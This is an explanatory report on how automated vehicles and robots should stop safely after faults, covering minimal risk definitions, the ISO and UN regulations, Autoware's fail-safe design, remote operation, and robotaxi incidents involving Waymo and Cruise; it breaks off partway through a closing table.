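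Soon afterwards, it may be better to brake gently and stop beyond the road. But if the electronics fail while the valve is moving to the gentler setting, the car could stop in the middle of the road. The same problem arises at a railway crossing, where the planner treats the tracks as a dangerous place to stop even if no train is in sight. Beyerer and colleagues added another valve that bypasses the regulating valve while it moves and applies a fixed setting, such as full braking. The planner has to make the change while that setting would still stop the car safely. This raised the computing time on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, from about 30 to 120 milliseconds, still less than the 250 available.

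The system worked in limited tests. Duerr and colleagues' method found the same settings as a direct calculation but took about an eighth of the time. Beyerer and colleagues installed the brakes in a Volkswagen Golf and made 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h. They switched off the anti-lock brakes and stability control, which a total electrical failure would also disable. For a given speed and setting, the car's position during braking varied by less than 6 m on a good road surface. In simulations of joining a motorway and turning left in a city, the planner found stops that avoided the other vehicles.

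Keeping the car in its lane is harder. The steering lock had not yet been built, so a person held the wheel straight in a second Golf during 36 stops from up to 80 km/h. After 80 m, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position was 0.77 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a car 1.8 m wide would end up partly outside a 3.5 m lane in about a quarter of such stops. Braking at 3 m/s² from 120 km/h takes 185 m, far beyond the distances tested. On a motorway, such gentle braking would best protect against a rear-end collision, but the longer stopping distance would also make the car most likely to leave its lane. Beyerer and colleagues did not estimate how many crashes the system would prevent, because that depends on how other drivers react.

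### Redundancy in a home care robot

Backup parts add costs beyond their purchase price, including wiring, space, testing and maintenance. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) count these costs and look for savings in a model of a level 4 car, treating safety as a fixed requirement. Removing parts alone offered little room for savings, and the best redesign reduced the cost by 5.55%. The model's figures are invented, so this percentage is only an illustration.

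A home care robot may have more to duplicate than a car. Two seven-joint arms have 14 motors in total, and adding a second motor to every joint would make the arms heavier, so they would need more power to lift a person and would hit harder in a collision at the same speed. A second always-on computer would drain the battery faster. A robotaxi can spread the cost of duplicate parts over thousands of trips a year, but a robot in a private home may serve only one or two people.

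Ferreira and Fallahi point out that the parts a machine needs after a fault depend on what it still has to do. A care robot that fails while lifting someone doesn't have to finish the lift if it can set the person down safely. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) recommends this kind of reduced operation where full redundancy is too expensive or unnecessary. The robot might need a simple backup controller, a small second battery, and brakes that can hold a person's weight.

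A machine with two controllers is not necessarily fail-operational. *AVD* (2026) describes a remotely operated wheelchair with a main computer and a separate safety controller. If the safety controller receives no valid message for 0.5 s, it commands the wheels to stop and applies the brake a second later. At 1 m/s, the chair would travel half a metre before the safety controller responded. The safety controller can stop the chair but cannot take over the driving. Stopping is reasonable on a level floor indoors, where the user remains seated, but it could leave the user stranded halfway across a road.

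## Choosing where a driverless car should stop

A driverless car that can still brake and steer after a fault has some choice about where to stop. Stopping in its own lane is quickest, but on a fast road that is usually the most dangerous place to stop. A hard shoulder or a car park is safer, but the car has to drive further with the fault to get there.

### What "minimal risk" means

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped condition that the user or the driving system puts a vehicle in to make a crash less likely when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition from J3016, the document in which the engineers' association SAE International also sets out the six levels of driving automation. The minimal risk maneuver is the driving that brings the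 vehicle to this condition.

BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in a British vocabulary of automated driving, gives a similar definition but covers other losses as well as collisions. BSI notes that the right condition depends on the road and the fault. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might stop immediately.

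Despite the name, neither definition requires the risk to be as low as possible. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised, but since June 2020 the entry has referred only to reducing the risk.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, finds another ambiguity in the term. People often use it to mean the place where a car ought to stop, but under SAE's text it depends on what the driving system can still do. Smith proposes a separate name for each meaning. The attainable condition is the best the driving system can achieve in its present state. The expected condition is the best a working driving system could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road.

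If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, perhaps no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. But suppose the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder. A stop in the lane may then be the best attainable outcome, but the car is still expected to stop on the shoulder. In Smith's view the driving system has failed, even if its designers did nothing wrong.

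Without this distinction, a badly designed car would meet the definition as easily as a good one. A car that can only stop in its lane would always reach its "minimal risk condition" and so count as level 4, even though stopping in the lane when the driver doesn't respond is classic level 3 behaviour. Smith would expect a car to stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. Smith acknowledges that someone then has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake motor, for example, could belong to either.

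SAE uses a different term, "failure mitigation strategy", when the driving system is too badly damaged to perform a maneuver and the vehicle stops itself in its path. An example is the hydraulic brakes that Beyerer and colleagues built for a total electrical failure.

### From the traffic lane to the car park

Smith also suggested ranking the places where a car might stop. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that drive a car on motorways while a driver stays available, lists several similar places. The table combines the two lists and adds what a car needs to reach each place.

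| Stopping place | What the car needs | Main danger once it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, without steering | Brakes | Traffic from behind, and on a bend the car leaves its lane |
| Its own lane | Brakes, steering and a view of the lane | Traffic from behind |
| The slowest lane | Also a view to the side and rear, and a gap in traffic | Traffic from behind, usually somewhat slower |
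| A narrow shoulder | Also a clear shoulder within reach | Passing vehicles may clip the part of the car still in the lane |
| A wide shoulder | The same | A vehicle may stray off the road |
| A car park | Enough working parts to leave the road | Little from traffic |
| A hospital entrance | Enough working parts to finish a longer trip | Little from traffic, and an ill passenger gets help |

The order can change with the circumstances. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider a stop in the lane less critical in a town than on a motorway, because traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles. They also warn that a shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes and may not have room for several cars from the same fleet.

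### What the car has to weigh

The choice starts with the reason for stopping. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) gives three examples of reasons for an MRM: a failure in the car, a risk of leaving the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain), and, at level 3, a person who does not take over when asked. A temporary stop in conditions the car can handle is not an MRM.

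Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons a driverless car might have to stop, including power failure, flash ice, a lost radio connection and passengers who interfere with the controls. The reason determines what the car can still do. For example, a car that loses its radio connection still has working brakes and sensors, while a car on flash ice needs more room for every maneuver even though nothing is damaged.

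The car next has to work out which places it can reach with its remaining abilities. If it can't detect traffic behind it, for example, it can't safely change lanes to reach the shoulder. For each place within reach, it has to compare the risk of driving there with the risk of standing there until someone moves it. ISO describes the aim as stopping in the safest achievable way, not as quickly as possible. The car should keep looking for ways to reduce the risk as it drives, and may break a traffic rule to do so. Collision avoidance keeps running throughout.

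How often a car stops also matters. Kröger and Brettin cite Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who judge a stopping place by its risk, how often cars have to use it and how reliably someone resolves the situation. A 1% chance of a crash per stop might be tolerable for a car that stops this way once in its life, but not for one that does so every week.

### A lost sensor at 100 km/h

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 100 km/h in the slow lane of a motorway when its long-range front sensor fails. Its other sensors can detect objects only up to 40 m ahead. There is no shoulder beside the car, but one begins in 600 m.

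If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in its lane after 96 m and 7 s. Just before the sensor failed, it showed that the next 150 m were clear, which is some evidence that the car will not hit anything.

To drive on to the shoulder, the car should slow until it can stop within the 40 m it can see. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², that speed is about 19 m/s, or 68 km/h. Slowing gently at 2 m/s² takes 4 s and 103 m. The car reaches the start of the shoulder after 31 s, moves across in about 4 s and brakes at 3 m/s². It stops about 41 s after the failure, 34 s later than if it had stopped in the lane.

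The risk of stopping in the lane depends on the traffic and on how long the car stays there. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use the lane and one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid a stopped car with its hazard lights on.

| Time in the lane | Vehicles arriving | Chance that one hits the car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 20 | 0.2% |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 3% |

If the shoulder is 100 times safer than the lane, a car stopped there for 30 minutes has only a 0.03% chance of being hit. Driving on to the shoulder is therefore worthwhile if the extra 34 s add less than about a 3% chance of a crash. Even a car so impaired that it crashed once an hour on average would have about a 1% chance of crashing in those 34 s. Such a car should go to the shoulder if it would otherwise stand in the lane for more than about ten minutes, and stop at once if help will arrive sooner.

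The result depends heavily on the figure of one driver in 10,000. If it were one in 100,000, the risk of standing in the lane for half an hour would be 0.3%, and the badly impaired car should stop at once. The comparison also treats all crashes as equally harmful, although a driver who hits a stationary car at 100 km/h will probably do more harm than one who hits a car moving at 68 km/h. If the car had lost all forward vision, it should stop within the 150 m that its sensors last detected as clear, rather than drive 600 m to a shoulder.

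In either case, the car has to warn the drivers behind it. Hazard lights help while it is slowing down, but during a lane change it needs its indicator to show which way it is going.

### How Autoware stops a car

Autoware's *Fail-safe* describes how Autoware, an open-source program for driving vehicles, stops a vehicle after a fault. The normal planner and the emergency planners send their commands to a selector, which passes on only one set. When the program detects an abnormality, its fail-safe module chooses a way of stopping and switches the selector to the matching commands.

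The car can stop in three ways. In an emergency stop, it brakes immediately and as hard as possible. In a comfortable stop, it brakes quickly but at a rate that passengers find comfortable. In a pull-over, it moves to the side of the road before stopping. The module can switch from a comfortable stop or a pull-over to an emergency stop, for example if a second fault disables the steering during a pull-over. By default, it cannot switch back.

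The module also tracks each maneuver, changing its state from normal to operating when the maneuver starts, and then to succeeded or failed. If a maneuver fails, the car generally tries another way of stopping.

The default launch settings turn off the pull-over, leaving only the two stops that do not take the vehicle to the side of the road. The car in the example would therefore stop in its lane even though it could have reached the shoulder, which falls short of Smith's standard. A developer can turn the pull-over on, but the vehicle then needs sensors and planning software that can find a clear place to stop and a gap in traffic.

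Autoware also returns to its normal state once the abnormality is gone. Under ISO's stricter standard, the driving system may not return to normal by itself once a minimal risk maneuver has started, and Kröger and Brettin note that a person must always be involved before the car resumes its trip. This prevents a car with a loose sensor cable from stopping and setting off again every few seconds.

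### The motorway rules in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 contains the most detailed figures for such stops. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. It applies to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current one allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk maneuver. The car must stop in the place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances, which may still be its own lane.

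The system normally asks the driver to take over and waits at least 10 s before starting the maneuver. It then aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 100 km/h, the car covers 278 m during the wait and another 96 m while braking. If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough for the car to stop in time, which at this speed means at least 374 m ahead. After a severe failure, the car may start the maneuver immediately and brake harder.

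The car normally may not begin a lane change in the first 3 s of the maneuver. It may begin sooner if it would otherwise miss the stopping place, for example because the shoulder is about to end, or if the change is no riskier than an ordinary one. It should also avoid making a vehicle in the other lane brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with a limit of 3.0 m/s² for an ordinary lane change.

These limits determine how large a gap the car needs. Suppose it wants to move into a slower lane in which another vehicle is approaching at 100 km/h. The other driver starts braking 0.4 s after the car crosses the line, and the two must stay at least half a second apart, measured at the car's speed. The gap needed is:

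0.4Δv + Δv²/(2 × 3.7) + 0.5v

Here v is the car's speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is going. At 90 km/h, the car needs a gap of about 15 m. If it has already slowed to 50 km/h, it needs about 39 m. Braking as soon as the car detects a fault may therefore make the shoulder harder to reach. The regulation suggests matching the speed of traffic in the other lane before moving over.

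If the car detects nobody approaching, it must still assume that a fast vehicle is just beyond the range of its rear sensors. On a hard shoulder, it may assume that this vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h or at 40 km/h more than the car's own speed, whichever is slower. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking.

The hazard lights come on when the maneuver starts and stay on after the car stops. The indicator replaces them during lane changes. The car may not set off again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. These rules assume someone is in the driver's seat, so they are less helpful for an empty car.

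### ISO's standard and the new UN rules

ISO's 2024 standard covers light vehicles at automation levels 3 to 5, including those without a driver. It classifies stopping maneuvers but sets detailed requirements for only the two simplest: a straight stop, in which the car brakes without following the lane, and an in-lane stop, in which it also steers to stay in its lane. ISO is drafting a second part on shoulder stops. The published part doesn't cover how a car should detect a failure and decide to start the maneuver, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

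The United Nations has also written rules for automated driving in general. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026. The rules are in two texts, which belong to separate international agreements. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

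The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

Both texts rely on a safety case. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. The manufacturer makes this argument instead of having to meet one performance figure. The drafts also use the term "mitigated risk condition", which avoids suggesting that the risk is as low as it could be.

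The new rules leave the stopping place largely to the manufacturer. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of draft guidance, they specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. Possible examples in the guidance are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. This flexibility makes sense because a delivery van in a town and a car on a motorway need different answers. But in an April 2026 comment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out that the text does not define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report stops in one. Regulators may therefore not learn that a car stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing, even if they learn about cars that failed to stop.

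The United States belongs only to the agreement behind the global technical regulation, so it would have to turn that text into national rules. According to Kröger and Brettin, an authority approves each type of vehicle in the European system, while US manufacturers assess their own vehicles voluntarily. In the United Kingdom, BSI has published guidance on remotely operated vehicles, Flex 1886. Brettin and colleagues cite its warning that braking straight ahead is probably not low-risk in many situations.

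The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets separate rules for cars that park themselves. Such a car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage. A brief error in its measured position is not a reason to stop. At these speeds, stopping on the spot is often reasonable, much as it is in a factory.

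### Getting a stopped car moving again

Once a driverless car has stopped, a person at a control centre usually has to find out why. SAE distinguishes two kinds of help. In remote assistance, the person gives the car information or advice, such as a route around an obstacle, and the car still drives itself. In remote driving, the person operates the steering and brakes in real time.

Delay matters less in remote assistance than in remote driving, because an assisted car's own system handles the braking and steering. If the camera pictures and the driver's commands take 0.25 s in total to travel between the car and the control centre, a remotely driven car covers 1.4 m in that time at 20 km/h and 5.6 m at 80 km/h.

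The operator also needs time to understand the situation. Kröger and Brettin describe someone who may be watching several vehicles, has had little to do for hours and must suddenly judge a complicated scene from incomplete data. The operator has to check the traffic and the passengers, find out whether the cause of the stop has gone, and plan a way back into traffic. Kröger and Brettin do not measure how long this takes. In the motorway example, another ten vehicles would come up behind the car every minute.

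The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows a fully automated car to leave its minimal risk condition only when the car's own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. In Germany, the operator reviews the maneuvers the car proposes and can suggest another. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that cannot move itself.

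Kröger and Brettin found no rules for moving a car whose fault persists. A car on a wide shoulder can wait for a tow truck. If the car is in a motorway lane, the operator may have to choose between leaving it there and letting it drive to the shoulder despite the fault. Moving it could make things worse, because the connection might drop or the fault might make the car swerve into a faster lane. It may also surprise drivers who have got used to the car being stationary.

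It can also be better to leave a car where it is even when it is fit to drive. Suppose a car stopped on a motorway shoulder because of heavy rain, and the rain has ended. To continue, it has to join fast traffic from a standstill. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the operator may reasonably decide to leave it there.

Researchers drew decision trees for five causes of a stop to see what an operator would face, using two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. In most cases the car could stop as intended, but in some it would have kept driving outside the rules or its design limits. Many paths ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The trees didn't include probabilities, so they can't be used to estimate how often each outcome would happen.

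Kröger and Brettin conclude that perhaps a car should not drive on a road where any stop it could make would be unacceptable, even if it drives well. Planning a route would then include checking for places to stop. A long tunnel without a shoulder, for example, might be off limits even to a car that can handle the driving.

### When the connection drops

Remote help depends on a mobile network that the car's maker does not control. Brettin and colleagues describe a driverless car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle. A remote driver steers it through, but the connection fails halfway along. The car has to stop by itself in a place where its driving system was not designed to work.

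An earlier study by members of the same group concluded that the obvious fallback, braking in a straight line, can be unsafe. They simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked with another vehicle behind it, and they varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time.

Other researchers have proposed that the car drive only while there is a clear corridor ahead in which it could brake without help. Another proposal is to choose routes with good network coverage and slow down where coverage is weak. These precautions reduce the danger but don't ensure that the car stops in a good place.

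Brettin and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a person may drive the car remotely only where the car can carry out a minimal risk maneuver without the connection. Nobody then has to prove that the network will never fail. At the construction site, the car would need a system that can find a safe stopping place among cones and workers, even if it can't plan a route through them. The proposal allows exceptions in emergencies, for example to rescue people from a natural disaster.

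The rule would make remote driving less useful, since companies often present it as the solution whenever a car cannot drive itself. It would also be expensive. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a system able to make such a stop without a human fallback is in effect a level 4 system, which many developers hope to avoid building by using remote driving. A system that only has to stop could still be simpler than one that has to complete the trip.

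## Harm from robotaxis that stopped, and from ones that moved

Driverless taxis have stopped on railway tracks, in floodwater and in front of an ambulance. They have also kept driving when they should have stopped. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, and most happened in California.

### Whole fleets at a standstill

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such incidents, describes human drivers swerving around the stopped cars.

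Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But requests came in faster than the assistants could answer, so some cars waited in the road.

Such a queue can build up quickly. Tandon and colleagues mention a team of 70 remote operators on duty at a time. If each request takes 30 s, the team can answer 140 a minute. Suppose 500 cars each drive for a minute between dark junctions and ask for help at every one. Each car then gets an answer only once every 500 ÷ 140 = 3.6 minutes, and it spends 2.6 of those minutes standing at a junction. With 100 cars there would be no queue. Because the whole fleet shares the same operators, one event that prompts many requests can delay help for any car that needs it.

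The cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing. Waymo has since updated the software to handle dark signals better, which should reduce requests.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in ordinary congestion around the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge, after a fireworks display at the bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, writes that people saw cars stand still for as long as 20 minutes, some in the middle of intersections. Waymo's staff and the fire department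 needed several hours to reach and clear the cars. Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its normal operations.

A driverless car uses electricity even when stopped, because its computers and sensors stay on. If these and the air conditioning draw 3 kW, a car with 9 kWh left in its battery can wait three hours. After that, it can't pull over even if a gap opens in the traffic, and a tow truck has to get through the same traffic to reach it.

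Nobody was hurt that night, but some cars also failed to stop when they should have. One with passengers inside drove over a lit firework. Trock reports that two cars caught fire this way. *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, mentions only one.

### An ambulance in Austin

In early 2026, a shooting in Austin, Texas, left three people dead and sent 14 to hospital. Tandon and colleagues report that a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene and blocked an ambulance on its way there. Axios, which they cite, identified the car as a Waymo. First responders had to move the car by hand. Tandon and colleagues don't report what the car had detected, how long the ambulance waited or whether the delay harmed a patient.

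Stopping near a shooting makes sense if the only aim is to avoid hitting people who may be running across the road, but an ambulance crew needs the lane. A human driver would probably have pulled aside after hearing the siren or seeing a police officer wave.

California has since written rules for such scenes, although they do not apply in Texas. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, describes them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the car and move it. Emergency officials can also electronically close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

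These rules should shorten blockages, but an ambulance would still lose a minute and a half if the company took 30 s to answer, the crew took 30 s to explain the problem and the car took 30 s to move. A car that has stopped because its software can't find a way through may also be unable to comply with an order to leave the area.

### On the tracks and in the flood

On 17 November 2026, a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks at a crossing in downtown San Diego. The warning lights were flashing and the gates were down. The car reversed clear of the tracks, breaking the gate arm. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, which summarises press reports, mentions no collision with a train. It does not state why the car stopped there or whether a person told it to reverse.

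Once the gates had come down, breaking the barrier was the right choice. Human drivers trapped on a crossing get the same advice, because a gate arm is cheap and easy to replace. The mistake was entering the crossing without being able to leave it. If the software had treated standing still as safe everywhere, the car would have stayed on the tracks. Local transport officials later called for more local control over driverless cars, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026).

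The next day, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. A second car broke down at another flooded junction. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* adds that Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet when it paused service at about 11 a.m.

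The car on Oak Street had some reason to stop, because its sensors may not be able to measure how deep water is, but it stopped where it held up everyone behind it. Tandon and colleagues describe a similar case in Austin, where several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather, as their makers intended, and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Police officers had to move them.

Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service from Monday, 23 November, ahead of the next storm's heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) gives the start as 4 a.m., with no end date. A car that stays in its depot can't block anyone, but people who would have ridden in it have to find another way to travel in the storm. Pausing service works only for dangers the company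 can foresee, so it would not have helped with the power cut.

### Driving into closed lanes

In its freeway incidents, Waymo's cars made the opposite error by driving into construction zones. In May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 when it reached a construction zone. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," he says in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Police followed the car. Waymo paused its freeway rides in several cities that month to improve how its cars respond to construction zones, and later recalled almost 3,900 vehicles over the problem.

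Despite the changes, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on 5 November, on the same highway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, the highway patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that a crew could clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo approached the stopped line of cars, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and paused. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back to waiting in line. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

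On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, the second such halt that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). To return, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

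The main objection to stopping on an open freeway is the traffic behind, but this objection is much weaker in both of these places. Cones had closed the construction lanes to other traffic, and the patrol cars had brought everyone on Interstate 280 to a halt. A closed lane with workers in it is much like a robot cell. The workers rely on the cones to keep vehicles out, so a car that has passed the cones by mistake should slow to a crawl or stop, but Slade says his car accelerated.

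### A car that stopped and then pulled over

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was responsible for the most serious of these cases. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and drove away. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, but then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the findings in January 2024. The software had registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and it did not recognise that a person was under the car. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over out of traffic, so the car was carrying out a minimal risk maneuver when it dragged her.

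If the car had stayed where it was, as Vasic and Billard advise for robot arms after a collision, it would not have dragged her. Staying in place is not always right, since a car knocked onto a level crossing ought to leave it. But when a car has hit something and its sensors can no longer locate that object, there is no good reason to assume that the space under the car is empty. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

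The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human operator, and General Motors later stopped funding the company.

Cruise's cars had already blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections in August 2023, and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it worked with Cruise on a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The 2026 regulations let the agency restrict where, when and in what weather a company may drive, so it could ban Waymo from freeways in November without closing down the service in cities.

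### What *When Stopping Fails* found

To show that a stop can be the wrong response even when it prevents a collision, Tandon and colleagues compiled a table of 11 entries from news reports, city documents and a legislative hearing. They labelled each entry as a weakness in perception (what the car detects), planning (what it decides to do) or control (how it carries out the decision), and gave seven entries two labels. Control appears seven times, planning six and perception five.

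These labels are of limited use for finding causes. An outsider who sees a car stopped in a lane can't tell whether its sensors missed a police officer, its planner found no route or it was waiting for a remote assistant. Tandon and colleagues worked from public accounts, and companies seldom publish the data that would show why a car stopped. During the power cut, the crucial detail was the queue for remote help, which none of the three labels describes well.

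Several entries in the table are about cars that moved, although its title refers to stopping incidents. Driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and one drove away from police officers who had stopped it. The Cruise car did additional harm by pulling over after it had stopped, although the survey's text suggests that the harm came from its sudden stop on top of the pedestrian. The case is therefore better evidence for staying still than against it.

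Five of the table's 11 entries come from the same hearing, and one concerns a delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine in Hollywood. Some entries describe a single event and others a pattern, such as San Francisco's complaint that robotaxis repeatedly blocked buses and trams. Tandon and colleagues call the table a small sample but say they aimed for a representative one. They don't explain how they searched for incidents or chose among them, so readers can't check whether they succeeded. They also don't calculate rates, so the survey can't show whether robotaxis block ambulances or stall on railway tracks more often per mile than human drivers do.

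Tandon and colleagues' proposals are more useful than their numbers. They want cars to recognise people with authority over traffic and follow their gestures and spoken instructions. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 s to decide. A car at 50 km/h covers about 9 m in that time, which is acceptable if the officer is some distance ahead. But missing 3% of gestures is a lot, and the tests used a limited set of gestures in controlled conditions. Smoke, bad weather or a parked fire engine could hide the officer's arms.

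A car that obeys gestures also has to check who is making them. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A car that drove off whenever a stranger told it to would be as easy to abuse, and more dangerous. Tandon and colleagues therefore suggest that the software estimate how likely it is to have read the gesture correctly and how likely the person is to be entitled to give it, and that the planner use both estimates. They also want the software to check that an instruction such as "pull over here" is lawful and safe before following it.

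For construction zones, they recommend a US government data format that lets road authorities publish lane closures in machine-readable form. This could have warned the Waymos on Highway 101 if someone had entered the closure, but coverage is still patchy. For cars that have already stopped, they think remote assistance and remote driving can help, though a shortage of assistants can limit this, as happened in the power cut.

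Better communication could plausibly have helped in Austin and on Interstate 280, where officers at the scene wanted the car to do something specific. It would have done little to help a car with an empty battery, or one stopped on trolley tracks with nobody nearby to direct it.

### What crash statistics leave out

Waymo's overall crash record is very good. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, Fortune reported that November. This is the company's own analysis, but the insurer-funded research by Teoh and colleagues also found far fewer crashes of several kinds.

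Federal totals for all companies are also low. According to the California State Assembly, NHTSA has received reports of 218 injury crashes and two deaths since it began collecting data in 2021. Of the injury crashes, 183 caused minor injuries and seven serious ones. These totals can't be compared with those for human drivers without knowing how far the cars drove.

These figures leave out the harm done when a robotaxi holds up an ambulance without touching it, because there is no crash to report. The person harmed may be a patient several streets away. If a two-minute delay lowered the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by ten percentage points, ten such delays would cause one extra death on average, but doctors could rarely tell which patients an earlier arrival would have saved.

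Injury rates also exclude near misses. The cars that drove into construction zones in November hit nobody, so those miles count the same as any other miles without an injury. The DMV acted because the incursions kept happening, though none had injured a worker.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that reports both Waymo's low rate of serious crashes and its cars' disruption of emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Blocked roads would cancel out the 82% reduction only if they caused 82 injuries of similar severity for every 100 injury crashes that human drivers would have had. The public accounts of the stopping cases above do not confirm any injuries caused by a stop. The cars' caution probably also accounts for part of their good safety record, so making them less willing to stop could reduce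 the benefit.

### Counting blocked roads

According to the California State Assembly, the DMV long knew about stranded robotaxis only from social media and news reports, even though such stops had become common. In a January 2023 letter, San Francisco's county transportation authority described unplanned stops that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. It thought emergency calls captured only a fraction of the stops, because most calls came late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car.

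The 2026 regulations require companies to report each "vehicle immobilization". They must state how long the car was stopped, what they tried before a person moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on railway tracks or was one of several cars stopped at once. Such a report would include most of what is missing from the accounts of the Austin case.

However, the definition covers a stop in an active traffic lane only if the car can't continue by itself, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The table applies this definition to the incidents above, including those that happened before the rule or outside California.

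| Incident | How it ended | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut | The cars finished their trips | No |
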